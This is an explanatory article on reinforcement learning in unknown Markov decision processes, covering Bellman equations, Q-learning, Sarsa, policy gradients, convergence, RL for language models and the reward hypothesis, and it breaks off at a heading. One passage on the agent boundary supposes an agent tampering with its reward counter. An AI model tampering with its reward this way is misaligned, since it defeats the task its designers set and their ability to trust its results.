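# Reinforcement learning in an unknown Markov decision process: expected reward, punishments and discounting

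## How is trial-and-error learning written down as a loop of steps?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program tries an action, observes what follows, and receives a number called the reward, which its designer has arranged to be higher when things go well. Over many tries, it shifts towards actions that brought more reward. Researchers have used the method to bring programs to human level on several Atari video games, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's large-scale use on language models to 2022.

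The loop builds on an older mathematical model, the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. MDPs come from operations research, the applied mathematics of running factories, stocks and services. By Dreyfus's account, Richard Bellman first became interested in multistage decision problems in the summer of 1949, while consulting for the RAND Corporation. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) uses the example of an ageing machine. At each stage, its owner can continue production, inspect a possible source of failure, or replace parts. The state lists how many items the machine has produced since each source of failure was last examined, and the aim is to minimise expected cost.

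Howard (2002) recalled a case from the days of vacuum-tube computers in which Sears, Roebuck needed a policy for mailing its catalogues. The model had about 50 states, each step lasted a season, and the reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues. Because a mailing also affected which state came next, the best policy differed from the one with the highest expected profit in the coming season. Howard put the predicted gain at a few percent of profitability, or several million dollars a year.

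Sears could work out its transition probabilities beforehand from its customer records. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't have these probabilities, so it faces an unknown MDP. Poole and Mackworth, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describe an agent that at the start knows only which states and actions exist. One of their examples is a grid game with monsters, prizes and a repair station. The agent doesn't know about any of these. It knows only that there are 250 states and 4 actions, which state it is in, and what reward it just got.

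### One turn of the loop

Most of the notation below follows Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a widely used textbook. Time runs in discrete steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ, a description of its situation, and picks an action Aₜ from those available there. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number that may be positive, zero or negative, and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. Then it picks again. Everything outside the agent counts as the environment, and the history of the two together is one long string:

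S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The reward for action A₀ is numbered 1 because it arrives with S₁. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) instead gives a reward the same number as the action that led to it, so the reward numbers in formulas from different books can differ by one.

The environment's side of the loop is the dynamics function

p(s′, r | s, a),

the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. For each pair of s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. Everything else about the environment follows from p. Summing it over the possible rewards gives the plain transition probability p(s′ | s, a), and weighting each reward by its probability gives the expected reward of taking a in s. In an unknown MDP the function p exists, but the agent cannot look it up. All it ever gets is one sample per step.

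The agent chooses actions using its policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. Learning means changing π based on experience, and the many rules for doing this all use the same loop.

### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's running example is a mobile robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The agent is the part of its control system that makes high-level decisions, and it distinguishes only two states, high and low battery charge. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one. At low charge it can also return to its base and recharge, an option omitted at high charge because it would be pointless. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the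 robot, which then receives a reward of −3 and starts again with a full charge.

Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as letters. With round numbers in their place, the whole environment fits into seven rows.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
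| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The fifth row, for instance, is p(high, −3 | low, search) = 0.4. Suppose the robot starts at high charge, searches three times and then waits, and the rewards are 2, 2, −3 and 1. It stays at high after the first search, drops to low after the second, and needs a rescue after the third. Given these actions, this run has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.064.

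The expected reward of a search at low charge is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. That is no better than recharging, and worse than the 1 from waiting. If only the next reward counts, a robot with a low battery should wait. We cannot tell just by looking at the table whether waiting is still the right choice once later steps count.

### What the state has to contain

A model that gives a battery just two states is sound only if those states satisfy the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of what comes next do not depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future.

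A real battery might well not fit the robot's model. If the gauge reads "high" for anything above half charge, a robot fresh from its base is less likely to drop to low than one that has already searched five times, yet the table gives both a chance of 0.2. Adding information to the state, such as the charge in percent or the number of searches since the last recharge, can fix this. The state can even contain the entire history. But adding information also increases the number of states, so the agent visits each one less often and learns about it more slowly.

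The same problem occurs in video games. A single screen of Pong, the table-tennis game, shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen, therefore took the last four screens as its input. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) found no game, among the Atari games they explored, in which four screens still left the state uncertain.

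When the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning* (2019) defines it as an ordinary MDP with two additions, a set of possible observations and a function that links them to the underlying states. The loop stays the same, except that at each step the agent receives an observation instead of Sₜ. The underlying states are still Markov, but the observations may not be. As Farahmand explains, an agent with access to the true state can act optimally using only the current state, whereas an agent without it may need to take earlier observations into account.

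An agent can get information that a single screen lacks either by receiving several recent screens at once or by keeping a memory. Hausknecht and Stone compared the two in games they had made partially observable by letting the screen flicker. One network received the last ten screens at once. The other was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and it received one screen at a time. Its early layers could not detect speed from one screen, so its memory had to make up for this, and some of its units came to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

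### Where the agent ends, and how long a step lasts

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors, gripper, sensors and battery, even though they are part of the robot's body. The agent can send a command to the wheels, for example, but a wheel may slip. The agent itself does little more than choose actions. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard task, much as people can understand how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

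The reward is also part of the environment, even if the circuit that computes it sits inside the same machine. For the can collector, this might be a counter in the bin. The reward is kept outside the agent because it defines the task. An agent that could set its own reward would not need to collect cans, since it could write a large number into the counter at every step. The model assumes that the agent cannot do this, but whether a particular robot can tamper with its counter depends on how it is engineered.

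The rule leaves some choice. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto pose this as an exercise and leave it open. Each choice gives a different MDP, with different states and different things that can go wrong between a decision and its result. One robot may even contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of a lower-level agent's state.

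The length of a step is not fixed either. Steps are successive decision points, and the time between them need not be equal. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, already allowed the process itself to determine when decisions occur. For Sears, a step was a season. For the can collector, it is one bout of searching or one trip to the charger, however long that takes. Ten steps can therefore mean ten seconds in one model and several years in another, which is easy to forget when comparing numbers between them.

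### Episodes and returns

The agent aims to maximise the expected value of the return Gₜ, which is the sum of the rewards from step t on. The form of this sum depends on whether the task ends.

A game of chess ends, and so does a run through a maze. Each such run is an episode. It finishes in a terminal state, after which the environment resets to a starting state, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. Here the return can be a plain sum,

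Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + Rₜ₊₃ + … ,

up to the final step.

A continuing task has no final step, and there the plain sum breaks down. A robot that waits for ever at 1 per step has an infinite return. So would a robot that earned 2 per step, and the sum could not rank one above the other. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, which shrinks each reward according to its delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

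With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted sum is always finite. Waiting for ever at 1 per step is now worth 1/(1−γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9, and earning 2 per step is worth 20. The choice of γ also affects which behaviour is best, since it sets how much a distant reward counts relative to a near one.

The discounted formula also covers episodes. Sutton and Barto treat the terminal state as one that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. An episode's return is then an infinite sum in which every term after the episode ends is zero, so the return stays finite even with γ = 1, as long as every episode ends.

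Take the four-step run from before, with rewards 2, 2, −3 and 1, and suppose that it ends there. Without discounting, its return is 2. With γ = 0.9 the easiest way is to work backwards, because each return is the next reward plus γ times the return that follows:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

So G₃ = 1, G₂ = −3 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1, G₁ = 2 + 0.9 × (−2.1) = 0.11, and G₀ = 2 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 2.099. The second search collected 2 cans, but the return from that point is only 0.11 because the rescue one step later had a reward of −3.

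### Values and the Bellman equation

The return from a single run depends partly on chance, so value functions average over possible runs. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy π. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s, even if π would have chosen another action, and follows π from then on. Both depend on the policy. For example, a robot's low-battery state has a higher value under a policy that recharges the battery than under one that keeps searching until the battery runs out.

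An agent could estimate V by brute experience, averaging the returns that followed each visit to a state, and with enough visits the average would converge on the true value. The backward step just used on a single run offers another route, since it also holds for averages. Applied to V it gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The inner sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards r. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the agent's choices and the environment's randomness. There is one such equation for each state, and when γ is below 1, only one set of values satisfies them all. Bellman's 1957 paper has a similar equation without the discount, in which the expected cost of producing N items is the immediate cost of the best decision plus the expected cost of producing the remaining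 N − 1 from the machine's resulting state.

For the robot, take the policy "search when high, recharge when low" and γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation for the high state is

V(high) = 0.8 [2 + 0.9 V(high)] + 0.2 [2 + 0.9 V(low)].

At low charge the robot recharges, earns no reward and moves to high charge, so V(low) = 0.9 V(high). Substituting this into the first equation gives V(high) = 2 + 0.882 V(high), so V(high) ≈ 16.95 and V(low) ≈ 15.25.

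These two numbers settle what to do with a low battery. Under this policy the three actions there have the following values:

- recharge: 0 + 0.9 × 16.95 ≈ 15.25
- wait: 1 + 0.9 × 15.25 ≈ 14.73
- search: 0 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 16.95 + 0.6 × 15.25) ≈ 14.34

Waiting has the highest immediate reward and recharging still beats it, for the same kind of reason that the best catalogue policy at Sears gave up some profit this season. At high charge, searching is worth 16.95 and waiting about 16.25. The policy therefore already picks the best action in both states, and its values satisfy a stricter form of the equation, the Bellman optimality equation, in which a maximum over actions replaces the average over π:

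V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

In a finite MDP with γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, and any policy that always picks a maximising action is optimal. So no policy does better than "search when high, recharge when low" at this discount factor.

All of this used the table. Sutton and Barto warn that an exact solution is rarely possible, since it requires known dynamics, enough computing power and Markov states. Backgammon has known dynamics and Markov states, but it has about 10²⁰ of those states, and they estimate that solving its equations would have taken the fastest computers of the time thousands of years. In an unknown MDP the dynamics are not given, so the agent has to approximate the solution from the transitions it experiences.

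### A language model's answer as an MDP

Text generation fits the same scheme, although the hard part sits elsewhere. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give a two-step example. The initial state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", so the next state is "The color of the sky is". It picks "blue", and the episode is over. Next to the robot, the parts line up like this:

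| Part of the MDP | Can-collecting robot | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| State | battery high or low | the prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | search, wait or recharge | the next token |
| Transition | partly a matter of chance | the token joins the end of the text |
| Reward | after every step | usually zero until the end, then one score |
| Policy | a rule for each battery level | the model itself |
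| Episode | none, the task continues | one complete answer |
| Discount factor | below 1 | usually 1 |

The transitions involve no chance and are known in advance. As Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness is in the policy, meaning the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The model also influences how long the episode lasts, because an answer ends when the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a maximum length. In classical tasks, the environment typically ends the episode.

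The reward is the hard part to write down. An office robot can count cans, but most questions have no similar measure of a good answer. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as an MDP with its reward function missing, which developers then have to construct from data, for example by training a second model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They apply this description even to mathematics. That seems too strong for exercises with a known solution, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Yang and colleagues list such checks, along with tests that run the code a model has written, as a standard source of reward. Sun and van der Schaar's description does hold for questions that nobody has answered yet.

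When the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ = 1, the value of an unfinished text is the probability that the model, continuing as it usually does, will reach a correct answer. If the model writes "blue" after "The color of the sky is" with probability 0.9 and something wrong otherwise, that text has a value of 0.9. Suppose also that one step earlier it picks "is" with probability 0.8 and otherwise "was", after which it reaches a correct answer half the time. The Bellman equation then gives the shorter text, "The color of the sky", a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Choosing "is" was worth 0.08 more than the average choice at that point, although its immediate reward was zero.

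Transitions are fully predictable only while the model writes on its own. Once it calls a search engine and the results are added to the text, the next state also depends on those results. The state is complete only while the whole text fits in the context. Yang and colleagues note that developers often cut the context down to a fixed window to save memory and computation, which can discard earlier tokens that still matter. A model that has lost the beginning of a long problem in this way chooses its next token under partial observability, like a Pong player who sees only a single screen.

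## How can an agent learn to act well without knowing how its world works?

The values of the can-collecting robot, 16.95 at high charge and 15.25 at low, came from a table of every probability and reward. Working out a policy from such a table is called planning. An agent in an unknown MDP has only samples to work from, and *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025) distinguishes learning from planning by this difference.

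A planner doesn't have to solve the equations by algebra. In value iteration, it starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, and puts that guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. The result is a better guess, which goes through the same equation again. For the robot with γ = 0.9, the first three sweeps look like this:

| Sweep | V(high) | V(low) | Best action at low charge |
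|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | wait |
| 2 | 3.62 | 1.9 | wait |
| 3 | 4.95 | 3.26 | recharge |

Each sweep accounts for one more future step, and the third is the first to give recharging a higher value than waiting. The policy is already optimal at that point, although the values are still far too low. Every sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so 49 sweeps are enough to bring both values within 0.1 of their true values. But every sweep uses the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know.

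### What the agent has access to

The difficulty of the problem depends on how the agent is allowed to collect samples. It is easiest with a simulator, a program that returns a next state and a reward for any state and action the learner chooses. The robot's designers could use one to run a thousand low-battery searches in a row without anyone having to rescue the robot. But the quality of what the robot learns is limited by how closely the simulator matches the office.

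An agent that learns by playing episodes can't jump to any state it chooses, as it could with a simulator. But it returns to a starting state whenever an episode ends, so a mistake in an Atari game can lose only that game. A language model in training is closer to having a simulator, since developers can restart it from any partial answer.

Learning is hardest when the agent is never reset and must continue from wherever its last action left it. The can collector learns this way, but it can recover from its mistakes because it can get from either battery state to the other. If it could also fall down a stairwell and break, it would sample that event once and be unable to collect any more data.

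### Estimating a model and planning in it

One way is model-based learning, in which the agent estimates the unknown transition probabilities and rewards from experience. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, divides by the number of times it tried that action in that state, and averages the rewards. Then it plans as though these estimates were true.

Suppose the robot has made ten low-battery searches and three ended in a rescue. It estimates the probability of a rescue at 0.3. The true value is 0.4, but the robot still plans to recharge. Its plan changes only if the estimate falls below about 0.14, which after ten searches means one rescue or none. That happens in about 5 percent of sets of ten searches, and the robot then plans to search with a low battery, even if everything else in its table is right.

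An agent that learns a model can reuse each sample in every later plan. Methods without a model may need many more interactions to find a good policy, as Murphy points out, which is a problem when real-world interactions are expensive. Developers often alternate between learning the model and planning with it, so that a half-learned policy helps to decide which data to collect next. The weakness of this approach is that errors in the model lead to errors in the plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict fifty steps in a row correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

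### Learning Q-values directly

Model-free methods let an agent learn how to act without building a model of its world. The best known is Q-learning, which Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, traces to Chris Watkins's PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Q-learning was new because an agent could in principle use it to learn optimal control without modelling either the transition probabilities or the expected rewards.

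The agent keeps one number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes that one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The first two terms in the brackets form a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current estimates. Subtracting the old value gives the temporal-difference (TD) error. The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update. The target is a single sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, so the agent needs many updates to approximate the average over next states that a planner computes.

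Take the robot with all Q-values at 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It starts at low charge and searches three times:

| Action and result | Target | Q-value before | Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| search at low, rescue, now high | −3 + 0.9 × 0 = −3 | Q(low, search) = 0 | −0.3 |
| search at high, battery drops to low | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | Q(high, search) = 0 | 0.2 |
| search at low, battery stays low | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | Q(low, search) = −0.3 | −0.07 |

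In the last row, the best Q-value at low charge is 0 because the robot has not yet tried waiting or recharging. The updated Q-value is therefore −0.3 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.3) = −0.07.

The robot took the same action in the same state twice, and the targets were −3 and 2. Neither is a good estimate of the value of searching with a low battery. The order also matters. If the successful search had come first and the rescue straight after it, Q(low, search) would now be −0.12. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate would always equal the latest target. A small rate, here 0.1, makes it a running average in which each new target has a weight of one tenth and older targets gradually lose weight.

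The noise remains even when every estimate is correct. The estimate of Q(low, search) is then at its true value of 14.34, but a rescue gives a target of 12.25 and a successful search gives 15.73, so the next search moves the estimate down by 0.21 or up by 0.14.

The maximum in the target also adds an error, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Murphy illustrates this with a choice between stopping at once for a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but if the agent has tried each of ten actions once, the highest of the ten rewards will average about 1.4, which makes moving on look attractive. Double Q-learning reduces this error by keeping two sets of Q-values, one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it.

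### Sarsa

Sarsa differs from Q-learning in one term. Where Q-learning uses the best action in the next state, Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa is named after the five items its update uses: s, a, r, s′, a′. In the robot's run, Q-learning raised Q(high, search) to 0.2 because it used the value of the best action at low charge, which was 0. Sarsa would have raised it to only 0.173, because the robot actually searched at low charge, and the estimate for that action was −0.3.

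Sarsa thus learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its experiments. If the robot acts at random in a tenth of its steps and takes the best action in the rest, its high-battery state is worth 16.58, and Sarsa's estimates settle around values consistent with that. Q-learning's estimates settle around 16.95, the state's value if the robot stopped experimenting. The gap is small here because a random action reduces the robot's reward only a little, and it grows when random actions do more harm.

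Singh and colleagues (2000) distinguish between off-policy and on-policy methods. An off-policy method such as Q-learning may update its values using hypothetical actions, while an on-policy method such as Sarsa uses only experience from the policy the agent is following. Off-policy methods can therefore learn from old data or another system's logs.

### Trying actions that look worse

After its three searches, the robot's Q-values at low charge are −0.07 for searching and 0 for the two actions it hasn't tried. Suppose it now always picks the action with the highest Q-value, and breaks the tie by waiting. Waiting gives a reward of 1, so Q(low, wait) rises to 0.1, and the robot keeps waiting for ever because that value remains the highest. Q(low, wait) climbs towards 10, which is the correct value for always waiting. The Q-value for recharging stays at 0 because the robot never tries it, although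 recharging would lead to a return of 15.25.

To escape this, the robot has to explore by trying actions that don't currently look best. Under the simplest rule, ε-greedy, it takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the waiting robot recharges about once in 30 steps. This is slow but enough, because every recharge leads to a period of profitable searching, and over time the values of those searches raise the value of recharging.

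ε-greedy pays no attention to how bad an action looks. Murphy compares it with Boltzmann exploration, in which an action's probability rises smoothly with its estimated value. Between two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 takes the lower one 5 percent of the time, and it does the same when the estimates are 1 and 9. A Boltzmann rule at temperature 1 takes the lower one 45 percent of the time in the close case and almost never in the other. Both rules can also make an agent dither, changing its mind at every step, when finding something new may require the same unusual action many times in a row.

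Another approach is to be optimistic about untried actions. No policy can earn the robot more than 2 per step, so no return can exceed 20. If every Q-value starts at 20, the first wait at low charge lowers the value of waiting there to 19.9, and a first search there that ends in a rescue lowers the value of searching to 19.5. Recharging is still at 20, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest value now recharges, without any randomness. Exploration bonuses work similarly. The designer adds a bonus to the reward for actions that the agent has rarely tried in the current state, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries them more often.

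In principle, there is a best balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows. Given a starting belief about which MDPs are likely, a designer could list every sequence of actions and outcomes, work out what the agent would believe after each, and choose the plan with the highest expected return. But with only two actions and two possible rewards, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 steps, so in practice designers rely on rules of thumb like the ones above. An agent that explores also really takes the actions it is trying out, including rescues.

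### Adjusting the policy directly

An agent can also learn without choosing actions by their Q-values. In policy gradient methods, the policy is a formula with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and learning changes the parameters so that the expected return goes up. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, runs the policy for a whole episode and then makes this change for each step t:

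θ ← θ + α γᵗ (Gₜ − b(Sₜ)) ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The sign of Gₜ − b, the return minus a number b, determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size affects how far. The factor γᵗ is included because the aim is to maximize the discounted return from the start of the episode. The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they don't appear in the update and the agent doesn't need to know them.

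The number b is the baseline. Any number will do if it doesn't depend on the action taken, and a common choice is V(s), the value of the state. What remains is then an estimate of the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better it is to take action a in s than to act as the policy usually does.

Suppose the robot always searches at high charge and picks among its three actions with equal probability at low charge. The Bellman equation then gives V(low) = 13.33. Each low-battery action has a preference that starts at 0, and the robot picks the action with probability proportional to the exponential of that preference. The next table shows the change in the preference for recharging after one step at the start of an episode, with α = 0.1 and each return set to its average.

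| Action taken | Average return | Advantage | Change without baseline | Change with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recharge | 14.14 | 0.81 | +0.94 | +0.054 |
| wait | 13.00 | −0.33 | −0.43 | +0.011 |
| search | 12.86 | −0.48 | −0.43 | +0.016 |

The last two columns both average 0.027, so the policy shifts towards recharging at the same average rate with or without the baseline. Without the baseline, that small average comes from large updates in opposite directions, so a few unlucky steps can shift the policy away from recharging. With the baseline, all three cases favour recharging, though some noise remains because actual returns vary around their averages.

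REINFORCE can update the policy only after an episode ends or, in a continuing task, after discounting has made later rewards negligible. Actor–critic methods avoid this delay by learning a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and replacing the full return with r + γV(s′). They then multiply the gradient by the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which serves as a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

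### Giving credit for rewards that come late

A reward often results from something the agent did much earlier, so the learning method has to credit that earlier action. Murphy works through a corridor of three squares in which the only reward is 1, for leaving at the far end. With one-step Q-learning, a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.9, the first episode raises only the value of the final move, to 1. The second raises the value of the move before it to 0.9, because that move leads to a square whose best move is now valued at 1. The third raises the value of the first move to 0.81. At this rate, in a corridor of a hundred squares, the reward would take a hundred episodes to affect the value of the first move.

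A Monte Carlo method uses the whole return as its target, so the first episode would update the estimates for every move made in it. But a whole return depends on many random rewards and transitions, so it varies a lot from run to run. A one-step target varies less but depends on V(s′), which may be badly wrong early in learning. An n-step return falls between the two, adding n actual rewards to an estimate of the rest. Another method averages the n-step returns over all n, weighted by a parameter λ that runs from 0 (one step only) to 1 (the whole return).

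Eligibility traces have much the same effect while the episode is still running. Each state–action pair has a trace that increases when the agent visits the pair and shrinks by a factor of γλ per step. After each TD error, the agent corrects the value of every pair in proportion to its trace. With γ and λ both at 0.9, an action taken ten steps ago still receives about 12 percent of the correction.

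The agent still cannot tell which action caused the reward. It gives recent actions more credit just because they are recent, and only through repetition can it separate the useful ones from those that happened to come shortly before the reward. If nearly every reward is zero, the agent may have nothing to assign credit for until it first reaches the goal by exploring.

### When Q-learning converges

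Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each value separately, as in a table. The usual statement of the theorem also requires bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at the right speed, so that for each state–action pair the rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

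The two conditions on the learning rates prevent opposite problems. If the rates shrink too fast, the agent stops learning before its estimates are correct. For example, rates of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to only about 1.64, which may not be enough to correct bad early estimates. If the rates don't shrink at all, the estimates keep jumping, as Q(low, search) does at a constant rate of 0.1. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. The robot can visit every state-action pair endlessly, so with ε-greedy exploration and such rates its Q-values would end up correct. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in the world with the stairwell.

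Singh and colleagues point out that a convergence proof for Sarsa has to specify the exploration in more detail, because Sarsa's values depend on how the agent behaves. Sarsa reaches the optimal values if exploration also fades away over time, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

These conditions fail for large neural networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, so the agent can't visit every state even once. It therefore uses a network to estimate the value of a new state from similar ones. But each update then changes the values of many states, including the one whose value serves as the target. The target moves as the network learns, which Murphy likens to a network "chasing its own tail".

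A small example by Baird from 1995 shows how badly this can fail. It has seven states and two actions, and every reward is zero, so every correct value is zero. Eight weights determine the estimates, and setting them all to zero would make every estimate correct. The agent evaluates a policy that always takes one action, using data from a policy that takes the other action six times out of seven. Under ordinary TD updates, the weights grow without limit.

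Baird's example combines three ingredients that Sutton later named the deadly triad: approximate values, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and off-policy data. The combination can diverge, but doesn't always. DQN has all three and still learned its Atari games. Drawing training data at random from a store of past transitions helped, as did computing targets with a frozen copy of the network that was refreshed only occasionally. Murphy reports a 2024 proof that TD learning with a neural network can converge even on off-policy data, under conditions that include a sufficiently wide layer and limits on certain weights and inputs. This result is still narrower than the guarantee for tables.

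For many kinds of policy, policy gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, though a much better policy may still exist.

### What current systems use

Developers of language models have mostly settled on policy gradients. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO dominate the training of these models, while value-based methods remain largely unexplored there. PPO is an actor–critic method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. GRPO has no critic, so it has the model write several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores.

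Nearly all of these methods assign credit by Monte Carlo. In GRPO's usual form, every token of an answer shares the same advantage, so a mistaken step in an otherwise correct proof gets as much credit as the step that corrected it. Yang and colleagues note that some researchers see benefits in using a critic for long tasks, where such coarse credit assignment should matter most. They suggest testing the neglected methods but don't claim that those methods would do better.

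Value-based methods are still used in video games, where there are only a few possible actions. According to Murphy, BBF, a descendant of DQN, was the best performer as of 2024 on an Atari benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play. Model-based methods have also been used in games. MuZero, for example, plans by searching through possible futures in a model it has learned.

The choice of learning method for a robot depends largely on what counts as an action. The can collector has at most three actions to choose from, so a table of Q-values suits it well. A controller that sets motor torques chooses from a continuous range, so Q-learning would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the action with the highest value. Murphy gives this as one reason to learn a policy directly, since a network can output a torque, or a probability distribution over torques, without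 any such search. Some actor–critic methods, such as DDPG, learn Q-values and train a second network to propose the best action. Real-world trials are expensive, which is a reason to use learned models and simulators. A designer can combine these with a directly learned policy by letting the robot practise in the model.

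## What does maximising expected reward commit an agent to?

Q-learning, Sarsa and policy gradients differ in how an agent learns, but they share the aim of a high expected return. Sutton and Barto call the assumption behind this aim the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of rewards. So a goal has to be expressed as one number per step, summed over time, and when outcomes are random, only the average of that sum matters.

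In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which goals meet these demands. They start from preferences rather than numbers. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as one working day of the can-collecting robot. A lottery assigns probabilities to several histories, and a goal is a ranking of lotteries. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which only determines which lotteries the agent can bring about.

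### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function and a discount can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four are the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to found expected utility theory in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

| Axiom | What it requires | An owner of the robot who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
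| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the owner prefers one or is indifferent | cannot rank more cans against less noise |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | prefers A to B, but reverses this once a coin toss may cancel either |
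| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | accepts no risk of a fall down the stairs, however small, for any number of cans |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | wants the robot to search next only if it has just waited |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u over histories, and expected utility ranks the lotteries. These axioms are enough to define a reward as the change in utility at each step, but that reward would depend on the whole history, so the robot or its designer would have to remember all of it.

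The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Write t·A for a step t followed by the history A. The axiom then amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Now let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is the backward rule for returns, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Both the reward and the discount come out of the owner's preferences. If one way of spending the afternoon is worth 5 more than another and γ(t) is 0.9, a morning search in front of both narrows the gap to 4.5, however many cans the search found.

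The discount γ(t) can vary from step to step, and it can be 0 where an episode ends. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the constant γ that most algorithms use. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing that a constant discount cannot represent every preference we might call rational.

### Which axioms people reject

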